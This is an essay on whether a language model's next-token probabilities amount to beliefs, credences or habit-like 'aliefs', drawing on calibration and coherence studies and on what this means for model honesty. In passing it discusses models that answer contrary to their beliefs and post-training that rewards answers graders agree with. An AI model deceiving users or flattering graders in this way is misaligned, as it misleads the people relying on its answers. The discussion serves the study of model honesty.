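# Belief or alief: how to read a language model's next-token probabilities, and what follows for its honesty

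## What next-token probabilities, beliefs and aliefs are

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and assigns a probability to each token that might come next. Tokens are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. Given the text "Fincher directed Fight Club. True or False?", a model might assign 75 per cent to the token "True", most of the rest to "False", and a very small probability to each of the many thousands of other tokens in its vocabulary. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, use this example, with an invented figure, to describe the common practice among researchers who test a model of treating the 75 per cent as its degree of confidence that David Fincher directed the film.

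On that reading the number is a kind of belief. It might instead be closer to what the philosopher Tamar Szabó Gendler called an *alief*, an automatic response that comes from habit and association, like the fear people feel on a glass floor they know is safe. Or it might only be a statistic about text. Which reading we choose affects whether it makes sense to call a model honest or a liar, and it is hard to choose without knowing where the number comes from.

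### How a model arrives at its probabilities

The model first turns each token of the input into a long list of numbers, arranged so that tokens which tend to occur in similar company get similar lists. A stack of processing layers then revises the lists in the light of one another, so that the one for "directed" comes to carry information about "Fincher" as well. The final layer produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. Scores can be any size, positive or negative, and a function known as softmax converts them into probabilities:

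pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, which whoever runs the model can set. The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes the values add up to 1.

Suppose, to keep things small, that only "True" and "False" have scores worth counting, 2.0 and 0.9. At a temperature of 1 the odds between them are exp(1.1), or about 3 to 1, which gives the 75 per cent. Halve the temperature and the odds square, to 9 to 1, so "True" rises to 90 per cent. Double it and they shrink to their square root, and "True" falls to about 63. As T approaches zero the top token takes everything. Nothing inside the network differs between these cases. The text and the scores are the same, and somebody has turned a dial. So anyone who wants to call 75 per cent the model's confidence owes a reason for reading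 it off at a temperature of 1. (There is a decent one: that is the setting at which the first stage of training normally scores the model's predictions.)

To produce text, the program picks each token at random, weighted by the probabilities. Asked who directed *Fight Club*, it may draw "David". It adds that token to the text, runs the extended text through the network again, and this time may draw "Fincher". The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it shrinks quickly as the answer gets longer. In an example from Keeling and Street, fifty tokens at 0.8 each have a combined probability of about 0.000014. That number is small mostly because there were many other ways to put the answer, so readers shouldn't take it as a sign of grave doubt.

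The scores depend on the network's adjustable parameters, whose values are set by training. The models Keeling and Street describe have hundreds of billions of these parameters. In the first stage of training, the model reads passages of text, largely from the internet, and predicts each token from the ones before it. The training procedure then applies a penalty of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next in the text. The penalty is 0.29 for a probability of 0.75, 1.39 for 0.25, and 4.6 for 0.01. After each batch of text, the procedure adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty.

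It's worth being exact about what this rewards. Say that in the training text a certain passage continues with "True" a fraction q of the time and with "False" otherwise. A model that gives "True" probability p pays, on average,

−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

and this is lowest when p equals q. The penalty is smallest, in other words, when the probabilities match the text. Truth comes in only to the extent that people write true things. Where most writers repeat a mistake, a model does best by expecting the mistake. On the other hand, predicting what people write takes a good deal of knowledge about what they write about. Keeling and Street's examples of gaps a model learns to fill include the capital of France, the product of a chemical reaction and the conclusion of a simple logical argument. One can look at this stage of training and see a machine for absorbing verbal habits, or a machine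 that had to learn facts to get its predictions right, and neither description is obviously wrong.

Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers train it further on examples of good answers, then usually apply reinforcement learning: the model writes answers, people or another program grade them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. A common version also penalises the model for drifting too far from where it started. At the ideal balance between reward and penalty, the new probability of an answer is proportional to the old one multiplied by exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose two answers start at 75 and 25 per cent, and β is 0.5. If the less likely answer earns one more point of reward than the other, its odds rise more than sevenfold and it finishes at about 71 per cent. The result is the same whether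 the graders preferred that answer because it was true, because it was polite or because it agreed with them.

After this training, the probabilities combine an estimate of how often a token follows in a body of text with a push towards the kinds of answer that graders liked. Many current assistants also write out their reasoning before they answer, and the probability of "True" after a page of reasoning can differ greatly from its probability straight after the question. So anyone asking whether "the model's probability" for an answer is a belief first needs to specify the stage of training, the temperature and the preceding text.

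### Belief and credence

Many philosophers and cognitive scientists define a belief by the role it plays, which is more useful for thinking about machines than the everyday definition of believing something as taking it to be true. The entry on belief in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science divides this role into three parts. First, evidence normally produces beliefs, as when seeing rain leads someone to believe that it is raining. Second, beliefs affect action. Sydney walks to the fridge because she wants a beer and believes there is one inside, but someone with the same belief who hates beer wouldn't go. Third, beliefs interact with a person's other mental states. Someone who believes that it is raining and that the picnic is outdoors can infer that the rain may spoil the picnic.

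None of this is specific to neurons, so we can ask whether a language model has beliefs. Philosophers disagree about what has to fill the role. Some think a belief is a representation stored in the mind that helps to cause behaviour. Others think it is a pattern in what someone is disposed to do, like extraversion, with no single inner representation behind it. The first group would look for beliefs inside the network, and the second would watch what the model does across many situations.

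Belief in this sense is on or off. A *credence* is a degree of belief, a number from 0 for certainty that something is false to 1 for certainty that it is true. On the usual textbook picture, a person who cares only about the money and has a credence of 0.75 that Fincher directed *Fight Club* would pay up to 75 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if he did. Whether full belief is just a high enough credence is an old dispute that this report doesn't need to settle. Not every number between 0 and 1 is a credence. Keeling and Street start from an understanding of credences as real mental states that, together with how much a person values each outcome, cause what that person does.

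The two numbers are also about different things. Credences are in *propositions*, the things sentences express, and "Fincher directed *Fight Club*" expresses the same proposition as its French translation. Softmax assigns probabilities to tokens. Taken at face value, the 75 per cent is an estimate of how likely the token "True" is to come next in this particular text. Keeling and Street point out that if researchers meant no more than this, talk of a model's confidence would be harmless shorthand. But researchers credit models with confidence about many things other than the next token. To do so they need a *bridge principle*, a rule that converts token probabilities into a credence in a proposition. The simplest such rule treats the probability of "True" as the credence, which can go wrong if, for instance, the model puts a lot of its probability on "Yes".

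### Alief

*Alief and Belief* (Gendler, 2008) begins with people who walk out onto the Grand Canyon Skywalk, a glass walkway about 4,000 feet above the canyon floor. They believe the glass will hold, or they would never have stepped onto it, yet something in them responds as if they were at a cliff edge. Gendler calls this response an alief and puts its content roughly as "Not a safe place to be! Get off!!" She calls it belief-discordant because it conflicts with what the visitors believe.

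More familiar explanations don't account for the visitors' hesitation. They aren't trying to deceive anyone, and they aren't deceiving themselves either, since they readily say that the walkway is safe. Nor have they forgotten that it is safe. Gendler argues that doubt doesn't explain the hesitation either. A person who gave the glass a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking would have good reason to hesitate, and there would be no need for a new word. But Gendler imagines her child in danger on the far side of a glass bridge. She thinks she would cross, exactly as certain of getting over safely as if the drop were five feet, and would still shudder.

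If Gendler is right, hesitation doesn't always measure credence. She doesn't discuss language models, but the same point may apply to them. The 25 per cent that went to "False" could reflect something like doubt about who made the film, or only which words tend to occur together, and we can't tell which from the number alone.

Another of her examples involves no fear. Gendler had left her wallet at home in New Haven and borrowed cash from a friend in Baltimore. She thanked him and explained that she needed it because she didn't have her wallet. Almost immediately, she said that she would just put the cash in her wallet, and started digging through her bag. Even though she was actively aware that she didn't have her wallet, habit still shaped what she said and did.

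She provisionally defines a paradigmatic alief as "a mental state with associatively linked content that is representational, affective and behavioral". Features of the subject's surroundings or inner condition activate it, whether or not the subject notices.

*Associatively linked* means that the contents form a cluster and tend to become active together because of what the subject, or her genetic ancestors, went through. The cluster has three parts. On the Skywalk, the representation is the look of a cliff, the affect is fear, and the behaviour is getting ready to retreat. An alief makes a movement more likely but doesn't guarantee it, and many frightened visitors still reach the middle.

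Gendler's word *paradigmatic* leaves room for aliefs that involve no obvious feeling, prepare no movement, or occur at so low a level that it no longer makes sense to speak of representation. But she describes an alief as a state in the brain of a conscious subject. A language model has no brain, and nobody has shown that it is conscious, so applying the term to a model stretches it.

A sight, a sound or a thought can *activate* an alief. Gendler suggests that just reading about vomit will have activated a mild alief in her readers. An alief is *occurrent* while its cluster is active. A person sitting at home has the Skywalk alief *dispositionally* if stepping on to the glass would activate it. Beliefs divide similarly into those a person is thinking about and those she holds without thinking about them at the moment.

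Strictly, then, a person alieves a whole cluster of cliff, fear and retreat. Gendler wavers on this and permits a looser usage, in which visitors believe that the walkway is safe but *alieve that* it is dangerous. Alief is hard to compare with belief without the looser usage, but that usage makes alief sound like an attitude to a proposition, which it isn't on her official account.

The bundle may not need a name. Nagel (2011), in *Gendler on alief*, observes that its parts seem to work in sequence, since the sight of the drop produces the anxiety and the anxiety contributes to the hesitation. An explanation could then describe the parts and how they interact. Gendler had already replied to a similar worry that needing three English terms to describe the state doesn't show that it consists of three states, and that belief and desire may themselves develop out of such clusters. Nagel is willing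 to keep the concept if there is something special about how the parts are connected, and she finds two features that set alief apart. Its representational part isn't required to be accurate, and it can lead to behaviour without the help of a desire, whereas Sydney's belief about the fridge affected her behaviour only once she wanted a beer. The abstract of Gendler's 2007 draft of *Alief and Belief* also describes alief as activating behaviour directly.

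### Evidence and habit

Gendler also separates alief from imagination. Believing and imagining both involve *acceptance*, which means regarding a proposition as true in some way, whether in earnest or in make-believe. She argues that alief does not involve acceptance, partly because people in an experiment balked at sugar from a bottle labelled "not sodium cyanide". Another reason is that alief is what she calls "hyperopaque", meaning that two phrases can set off different aliefs in someone who knows that they mean the same thing.

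| | Belief | Imagination | Alief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it involve acceptance? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does it track reality? | Yes | No, and it isn't meant to | No, though a clash with belief is a fault |
| Can one have it at will? | No | For the most part | No |
| What changes it? | Evidence | Mainly choice | Habituation, which builds new associations |

Neither belief nor alief can be adopted at will, as the third row shows, but the reasons differ. Believing at will is close to a contradiction, because to believe something is to take it as true. The obstacle for alief is practical, since nobody can form a pattern of association just by deciding to. People can knowingly influence their aliefs, though. Gendler sets her watch five minutes fast and feels hurried when she looks at it, even though she knows she has changed it.

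The last row has drawn the most criticism. Gendler (2008), in *Alief in Action (and Reaction)*, describes alief as roughly an "innate or habitual propensity" to respond to an apparent stimulus. In passages that Nagel quotes, Gendler writes that belief is "subject to immediate revision" when a person's total evidence changes, whereas aliefs are "insensitive to the possibility that appearances may misrepresent reality". A man on the Skywalk would stop saying the glass was safe if the staff told him it had cracked, but he would go on trembling even if they told him it was sound. Crossing every day for a month might cure the trembling.

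This seems right as a tendency, but a strict test would count some states as beliefs that aren't and exclude some that are. Marley-Payne's *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* describes a student who has seen a watertight proof that there are different sizes of infinity but needs several readings before he believes it. He surely does end up with a belief, even though it didn't form immediately.

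Nagel argues from the other direction, citing a gambling experiment by Antoine Bechara and colleagues. Players drew cards from four decks, two of which lost money in the long run. They began to sweat slightly before drawing from the bad decks, and to favour the good ones, before they could report feeling or knowing any difference between the decks. By about the fiftieth card they had a hunch, and by the eightieth most of them could explain it. If that is right, their gut reactions followed the evidence sooner than their considered judgement did. Later researchers argued that the players could have reported more than Bechara's questions brought out, but they too accept that people can make intelligent choices without conscious judgement.

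Madva (2015), in *Why implicit attitudes are (probably) not beliefs*, thinks that ready revision is too strict a requirement, since it would deny beliefs to infants and animals and rule out irrational beliefs in adults. He proposes instead that a belief has to be sensitive to the logical form of other thoughts, so that it responds differently to "John is a mason" and "John is not a mason". A state that responds only to the pairing of "John" with "mason" is just an association. This weaker requirement seems better suited to language models, since it would be odd to deny a machine beliefs for failing the test of ready revision when the student of infinity fails it too.

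Models also fit awkwardly into the contrast between evidence and habit, because their probabilities change in both ways. Training shifts them gradually over vast amounts of text, which resembles how habits form. A single new sentence in the input can also shift them immediately, without changing the parameters, which resembles a response to evidence.

### Why honesty depends on the answer

The 75 per cent on "True" may be like a person's confidence about who directed a film, like the shudder on the glass, or like neither. The difference matters for judging whether a model is lying, because philosophers usually define a lie as an assertion the speaker believes to be false, so the same words can be a lie or an honest mistake.

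Suppose the model outputs "False", as it will about one time in four, and the user reads that answer. If the 75 per cent on "True" is a credence, the model has put forward something it believes is probably untrue, although the answer was drawn at random and the model need not have intended to mislead. If the number is more like an alief, it shows which way the model leans, and whether the answer was sincere depends on a separate belief, if the model has one. If the number is neither, the answer is an error like a misprint in a timetable.

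According to Keeling and Street, researchers who develop ways of measuring a model's confidence typically say they want to train honest models, but some have noticed that a model might give well-calibrated figures simply by imitating a well-calibrated person. Figures are well calibrated if, for example, 80 per cent of the statements the model rates at 80 per cent turn out true. Such figures would be useful to anyone deciding how far to rely on an answer, but they would not show whether the model has any view of its own to be honest about.

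## The view that token probabilities are degrees of belief

When someone asks a model whether Fincher directed *Fight Club*, the model assigns a probability to each possible reply. If "Yes" gets most of the probability, it is natural to think that the model leans towards the claim. This lean comes from the model's own workings and largely determines how often the model answers yes. Anyone can test for it with any claim that can be phrased as a question. A state that played the same role in a person would be a fair candidate for a degree of belief.

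In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) turn this thought into a definition of credence that uses only next-token probabilities. The definition doesn't apply to every model, because on their account some models have no beliefs.

### Which models could have beliefs

Hofweber and colleagues don't trust the quick argument that all large models have beliefs. The argument is that the models know that Paris is the capital of France, and whoever knows something believes it. But people can learn about the local wildlife from tracks in the snow, even though the snow knows nothing about animals, and a model might likewise carry information without believing any of it. Hofweber and colleagues grant, for the sake of argument, that a model's internal states represent the world, and ask what more a belief needs.

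They answer that a belief has to aim at truth. Someone who falsely believes she is head chef at a French restaurant has made a mistake, while someone who merely imagines it hasn't. So a state is a belief only if being false is enough to make it defective.

A model straight out of the first stage of training doesn't meet this condition, because the job of its internal states is to help predict text. It may well have built up a picture of the world along the way, since that helps with prediction. But a false picture that predicted the text better would do the job better. Post-training can give the states another job. When raters reward true answers, training favours states that lead to true answers, and truth becomes part of what those states are for. Hofweber and colleagues think that a camera feed could have the same effect, and so could training text that somebody picked because it was true.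 (Text that merely happens to be true wouldn't be enough.)

They conclude that norms of rationality, such as the norm against believing both a claim and its negation, apply to models that developers have fine-tuned for truthfulness. Such a model is irrational if it breaks these norms. A model that has had only the first stage of training is *arational*, like a toaster. It breaks no norm by contradicting itself, and the text it learned from is full of contradictions.

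The account is vague about how much training for truthfulness a model needs. Hofweber and colleagues admit that raters can only reward what they believe to be true, and that it is unclear exactly what gives a state the aim of truth. Raters also reward politeness and agreement, so ordinary post-training gives a model's states several aims.

### From "Yes" to a credence

Suppose a model does have beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues call their rule for measuring the strength of those beliefs the *Minimal Assent Connection*. To find the model's credence in a proposition p, they start with the question "Is it the case that p?" and look at the probability that "Yes" comes next:

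cr(p) = P("Yes" | "Is it the case that p?")

This figure is too low, because the model can also assent with "Yeah", "indeed" or "I couldn't agree more". Forcing it to choose between "Yes" and "No" would help, but that means altering the model or the question, and they want a rule that works on any model as it stands. So they add up the probabilities of all the ways of assenting and call the sum as(p). The result is still too low, since some of the probability goes to replies that dodge the question, such as a statement that an AI can't discuss these things. They therefore add up the ways of dissenting too, which gives ds(p), and take assent as a share of the two:

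cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

Nobody can list every way of agreeing, so for practical purposes they allow an approximation that counts only "Yes" and "No".

Keeling and Street set out the same three steps, which they call the simple, additive and normalised bridge principles, in order to criticise them. An invented example shows how much the choice between them matters. Suppose that after the question about Fincher a model gives 0.62 to "Yes", 0.08 to "Yeah", 0.20 to "No" and 0.10 to tokens that neither affirm nor deny.

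| Rule | Calculation | Credence |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Additive | 0.62 + 0.08 | 0.70 |
| Normalised (the Minimal Assent Connection) | 0.70 / 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Approximation with "Yes" and "No" only | 0.62 / 0.82 | 0.76 |

The network and the question are the same in every row, but someone betting on the model's behalf would pay at most 62 cents for a one-dollar ticket under the simple rule and at most 78 cents under the normalised one.

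All of these rules assume that the model's answers reflect what it believes. Hofweber and colleagues say that they measure only "revealed belief", and that their definition won't work for a model that has learned to answer contrary to its beliefs. This limits its use for detecting lies.

### Doubts about the measurements

Keeling and Street defend three increasingly sceptical claims about credences in language models. Their semantic claim is that researchers who say a model has 75 per cent confidence generally mean it literally, as the same kind of state a student has when she is 75 per cent sure of an exam answer. Their metaphysical claim is that models plausibly have such states, but that the evidence is inconclusive. Credences might best explain some abilities, such as finding a way through a simulated place by text commands and then describing its layout, but a grasp of statistical patterns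 in language might also explain them. Their epistemic claim is that even if models have credences, the usual measurements may not track them.

Hedging words are one problem for reading token probabilities as degrees of belief. The normalised rule counts "Yes" and "No" because of what they mean, and ignores "triangle" because it is irrelevant to the question. But the rule also ignores "probably", "unlikely" and "unsure", which are relevant. Keeling and Street see no obvious way to include them, since nobody knows how to combine, say, 70 per cent on "Yes" with 12 per cent on "probably" into a single figure.

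Hofweber and colleagues leave hedges out on purpose. They treat "I am quite sure that p" as two statements, p itself and a comment on the speaker's own confidence. A well-functioning model's comments should match its credences, and nobody could check whether they do if the credences were calculated partly from the comments. This is a sensible reason, but leaving hedges out has a drawback. If a model gives 0.08 to "Yes", 0.02 to "No" and 0.90 to "Unlikely", the rule assigns it a credence of 0.80, although it would nearly always reply that the claim was unlikely.

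Wording is a further problem because models can give different probabilities for "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?", even though the two questions ask the same thing. A bridge principle has to pick one of these probabilities. Post-training may make this problem worse. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compares the base version of Llama 2, which has had only the first stage of training, with its chat version. Rewording the question shifted the chat version's answers more, and the base version was already well calibrated on individual wordings. The comparison covers only one pair of rather old models.

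### The temperature objection

The temperature setting changes these figures too. In the invented example, the odds of "Yes" against "No" are 3.1 to 1, which gives the 0.76 in the table. At a temperature of 2, the odds fall to their square root, about 1.76 to 1, and the figure falls to 0.64. The simple rule's figure can fall much further. If the leftover 0.10 were spread evenly over a thousand tokens, those tokens would together take most of the probability at the higher temperature, and "Yes" would fall from 0.62 to about 0.07. Any credence the model has is presumably in its parameters, which the temperature setting doesn't change.

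Keeling and Street raise this objection about the spread of answers over many trials. They reply that the model learned its probabilities at the temperature used in training, typically 1, and that other temperatures distort them. They make a similar point about sampling, where the undistorted method is to keep all the tokens rather than discard the unlikely ones first, as some programs do.

The reply is convincing for a model that has only been pretrained, but less so after post-training. Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic report in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) that models trained with human feedback looked very badly calibrated, but that raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three evaluations. With two options, that adjustment lowers a probability of 99 per cent to about 86 per cent.

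Someone who thinks token probabilities are degrees of belief could read them at a temperature of 1 and call the model overconfident, or say that the probabilities at a temperature of 2.5 show its real confidence. But if they choose the temperature because it makes the model look calibrated, they can't then use that calibration as evidence that the probabilities are degrees of belief.

### Calibration before and after post-training

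Kadavath and colleagues also found early evidence for the view. They paired each multiple-choice question with its correct answer and with a randomly chosen wrong one, and asked the model whether each proposed answer was true or false. For a model with 52 billion parameters, the probability of "True" matched the share of proposed answers that were true quite well. They wrote that if a model does better than chance on this test, and especially if it is calibrated, the probability "indicates whether the model believes a response is valid". However, adding "none of the above" to a list of options made both accuracy and calibration significantly worse.

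A single token can answer a true-or-false question, but most answers are longer and can be worded in several ways, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, therefore drew 50 answers to each question at a temperature of 1 and used another program to group those that meant the same. They measured a model's confidence as the share of its answers in the largest group. In more than 650 tests on trivia and mathematics, with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly. The small ones were about as well calibrated as the large ones.

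Nakkiran and colleagues also explain why this should happen, although nobody trained the models for it. Suppose a model is 70 per cent confident on a group of questions and gets only 60 per cent of them right. Shifting some probability away from its favourite answers would lower its training penalty. With two possible answers, the average penalty would fall from about 0.696 to 0.673. Training that reduces the penalty effectively should find such an easy improvement. To make the correction, though, the model needs some internal estimate of how likely it is to end up with a Paris-type answer before it produces the first token. They fully prove one step of this argument, offer partial support for the others, and report experiments that support the argument as a whole.

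The argument depends on the penalty used in the first stage of training, so it gives no reason to expect calibration once developers train for something else. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one Mistral model. The base version and one trained further on example answers were both better calibrated than one trained on people's preferences between answers.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) measured the damage in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. They gave six open models four-option questions from 57 subjects and read off the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D. They sorted these probabilities into ten bands and measured the average gap between the probability given to an answer and how often that answer was correct in each band. The table shows the gap in percentage points. The last column shows the results with the markers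 that format text as a conversation between a user and an assistant.

| Model | Base version | After post-training | After post-training, in chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 6.6 | 11.8 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 4.3 | 24.0 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 4.0 | 11.3 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 6.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 10.3 | 22.3 | 24.5 |

Accuracy rose by 3.7 points on average after post-training, even though the models' probabilities became a worse guide to their accuracy. The way developers score models may partly explain this. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so even a blind guess has a better expected score.

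These results are a problem for Hofweber and colleagues. Calibration is the most impressive evidence that token probabilities are something like credences, but it is best in base models, which on their account generally have no beliefs. Assistants, which may have beliefs, are less well calibrated. A defender of the view therefore can't use the calibration of base models as evidence about assistants. The view could still be right, since an overconfident person still has credences.

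Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models a question with a proposed answer and asked whether the answer was correct. The probability of "True" was on average about 16 points higher when the answer appeared in the assistant's part of the conversation than when the same answer appeared in the user's. This is also hard to reconcile with a single credence per proposition. A person might reasonably treat having chosen an answer as some evidence for it, but the experimenters had supplied these answers, including wrong ones, and the extra confidence made calibration worse.

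### Do the probabilities fit together?

We can check a model's probabilities against the facts, which tests calibration, or against each other, which tests coherence. If a model's credence that it will rain is 0.7, for example, its credence that it won't should be 0.3. *Probabilism* is the view that credences ought to obey this and the other laws of probability.

Hofweber and colleagues defend probabilism for truth-seeking models with an argument from the philosopher James Joyce. The argument scores credences by their squared distance from the truth, counting a true proposition as 1 and a false one as 0, so lower scores are better. A model with a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain scores 0.4² + 0.6², or 0.52, whether or not it rains. With a credence of 0.5 in each, it would score 0.50 either way. For any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is closer to the truth in every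 possible case, so a believer that aims at truth has a reason to avoid incoherent credences.

Under the normalised rule, the shares for "Yes" and "No" in reply to one question add up to 1 by arithmetic, so they can't show whether a model's probabilities for a claim and its negation are consistent. Testing this requires asking about the negation separately, as Li, He and Li (2026) did in *Beyond Calibration* with Alibaba's open model Qwen3.8-27B. They used 160 short texts, each with exactly one of three labels. For example, one sentence might follow from another, contradict it or do neither. For each label, they asked whether it was true that the label applied, and then whether it was true that it did not. They collected the probability on "yes" and "no", ignoring capitals and spaces, and rescaled the two to add up to 1, so their method is close to Hofweber and colleagues' approximation.

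The sum of the probabilities the model gave to a claim and its negation differed from 1 by 0.293 on average. In 196 of the 480 pairs, the model favoured "no" for both. When the label was "entailment", meaning that one sentence follows from the other, it gave an average probability of 0.11 to the claim that the label applied and only 0.42 to the claim that it didn't. The model was no more coherent where it was more confident. Often the probability that a label applied was close to zero, but the probability that it didn't apply was well below 1. Li and colleagues attribute this to how the measurement handles negated questions, rather than to uncertainty about the label.

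Hofweber and colleagues can reply that an incoherent model can still have credences, because coherence is a norm that credences ought to satisfy and they deliberately left it out of their definition. This is fair, because people are incoherent too. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) uses data from Americans who estimated Trump's and Biden's chances of winning particular states in 2020. The sum of a person's two estimates differed from 1 by 0.248 on average. The tasks are too different for a close comparison with Qwen's 0.293, but nobody concludes from the human figure that voters have no degrees of belief.

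Hofweber and colleagues add that a post-trained model has to fit contradictory text as well as the truth. When it contradicts itself, it is hard to know whether it has failed to fit the truth or succeeded in fitting the text.

A more serious problem appears when researchers ask a model to write down its probabilities. The sum of Qwen's written probabilities for a claim and its negation was off from 1 by 0.122, less than half the error for its token probabilities. But the written probabilities tended to add up to more than 1, while the token probabilities added up to less. If the model has one credence in each claim, the two measurements can't both be accurate.

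Newer and larger models do much better with written figures. When GPT-5 took the election task, the sum of its estimates for the two candidates differed from 1 by an average of only 0.00004. But the model could see its seven most recent answers, so it could have got the second figure by subtracting the first from 100. In 18.8 per cent of the relevant judgements, it also broke another law of probability by rating two events together as more likely than one of them alone. Human participants did this in 58.5 per cent of such judgements.

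Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, removed the chance to copy by asking every question in a separate conversation. One item concerns a textile plant that may close and a newspaper whose reports may be careful or careless. The correct chance that the paper is careful is 0.258. The plant then has a 0.114 chance of closing if the paper is careful and a 0.374 chance if it is careless, so the overall chance has to be

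0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

Potash asked seven models for each of these quantities and compared each model's direct answer for the plant with the one its other answers implied. The two differed on average by 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the least coherent of the seven, the gap was equivalent to about 9 points near the middle of the scale.

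So the best current models can produce coherent probabilities, even when the probabilities being compared come from separate conversations. But the models wrote these numbers out, usually after working through the problem, and good arithmetic may explain much of the agreement. The results don't show that the probability of "Yes" immediately after a question is coherent. One could reasonably hold that a model's credences are whatever it reports after reflection, but that gives up the idea that token probabilities are the credences. It also reintroduces chance because, as Keeling and Street observe, a written figure is sampled from several the model might have produced.

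### Why calibration does not show belief

Calibration on its own is easy to achieve. In Kadavath and colleagues' test, half the proposed answers were true, so a program that gave each a probability of 50 per cent would have been perfectly calibrated without distinguishing true answers from false ones. A calibrated model is interesting only if it also gives high probabilities to some claims, most of them true, and low probabilities to others, most of them false. The better models do this, so their probabilities carry information about which claims are true.

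But Nakkiran and colleagues explain the calibration without mentioning belief. Their explanation requires a penalty for bad predictions, a training procedure that is good at lowering the penalty, and a model that can anticipate its own answers. If those are enough, we should expect calibrated probabilities whether or not the model takes anything to be true, so finding them is little evidence either way.

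Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans raised a worry that supports the same conclusion in their 2022 paper on teaching models to put their uncertainty into words: a model might be imitating a well-calibrated person. For example, a model might continue a text in which a careful forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance of rain, and do it well because it has learned how such forecasters write. Its figures might be exactly as reliable as hers, but they would still be predictions of what she would say. The model might continue a reckless forecaster's text just as faithfully.

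To match a calibrated speaker on unfamiliar questions, a model needs more than the right tone. It needs some way to tell the questions it will probably get right from the ones it won't. Lin, Hilton and Evans report evidence that GPT-3 could do this to some extent. Its ability to stay calibrated on new kinds of question depended on internal representations, formed in the first stage of training, that correlated with how uncertain its answers were. This makes it unlikely that the model was only copying a manner of speaking. But a model could carry information about its own reliability just as snow carries information about the animals that have crossed it, and Hofweber and colleagues themselves insist that carrying information is not enough for belief.

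## The view that token probabilities are aliefs

On the alief view, next-token probabilities are like habits. Repetition builds them, the preceding words trigger them, and they prepare a response without any real judgement. Habits can still carry information. A driver who brakes when a ball rolls into the road has learned that a child may follow it, but she doesn't need to think about that before her foot moves.

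Nobody seems to have defended this view in print using Gendler's term "alief". She wrote about people, and the philosophers who come closest to applying the idea to language models write about association without mentioning alief. But her argument about poison labels and their argument about how models change together make a reasonable case for the view.

### The cyanide labels

In 1986 the psychologist Paul Rozin and his colleagues had participants watch sugar being poured from a shop-bought packet into two clean bottles. The participants then labelled one bottle "sugar" and the other "sodium cyanide, poison", choosing for themselves which bottle got which label. Rozin, Grant and colleagues (2007) recall in *Head versus heart* that most participants were afterwards more reluctant to drink sugar water from the bottle labelled cyanide. The label carried no information about the contents, since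 the participants had seen the sugar go in and had placed the label themselves.

This doesn't yet show that alief can occur without acceptance, because acceptance includes imagining something as well as believing it. Someone who looks at a cyanide label may briefly imagine that the bottle holds cyanide. A follow-up by Rozin, Markwith and Ross (1990), *The Sympathetic Magical Law of Similarity, Nominal Realism and Neglect of Negatives*, makes it much harder to explain the reluctance that way. The experimenter poured cane sugar into two bottles and told participants what it was. One label read "sucrose, table sugar". The other read "not sodium cyanide, not poison" and had a skull and crossbones preceded by the word "not". Participants again decided which bottle got which label. The experimenter then added sugar from each bottle to a separate cup of Kool-Aid, and participants chose a cup to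 drink from. Many were still reluctant to drink from the "not sodium cyanide" cup, although the effect was somewhat weaker than in the original study.

In *Alief and Belief*, Gendler describes these participants as having an active alief with the content "cyanide, dangerous, avoid". They didn't believe that the cup contained cyanide, and the label invited them to imagine that it didn't. Imagination could explain their hesitation only if they imagined the poison, then cancelled the thought, and the cancelled thought still affected their movements. Gendler thinks it far simpler to say that the word "cyanide" activated its usual associations and that "not" failed to stop them. Something can trigger an association whatever attitude a person takes to it, even when she hasn't noticed it and so has no attitude to it at all.

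Hyperopacity follows from this. Lois Lane can believe that Superman flies without believing that Clark Kent does, but only because she doesn't know that they are the same man. Gendler says that even while she holds vividly in mind that "not poison" and "safe to consume" apply to the same substances, the two phrases might set off wildly different aliefs in her. She argues that imagination works differently, because if someone keeps in mind that two descriptions mean the same thing, imagining one is also imagining the other.

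The strength of such reactions also seems to depend on how researchers ask about them. In one survey that Rozin and colleagues report, students considered wearing a freshly laundered sweater that a convicted murderer had worn for a day. When students rated how pleasant this would be, 18 per cent were indifferent. When other students said how much they would hypothetically pay to avoid it, 52 per cent said nothing. Nearly half would still have paid something, but students evidently show a weaker reaction when asked about money than when asked about feelings.

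### The same pattern in a model

A researcher could look for something similar in a language model by describing the sugar going into both bottles, saying that a coin toss decided the labels, and asking whether the drink from one of them is safe. In an invented example, the model assigns 97 per cent to "Yes" and 3 per cent to "No" when the label reads "sucrose", but 88 and 12 per cent when it reads "not sodium cyanide". The gap between the two tokens' scores is then about 3.5 for the first label and 2.0 for the second. If the model also reliably generates the answer that both bottles contain only sugar, that 1.5-point difference looks a lot like the participants' reluctance. A test for hyperopacity would compare "not poison" with "safe to consume", in a prompt that first states that the two mean the same here.

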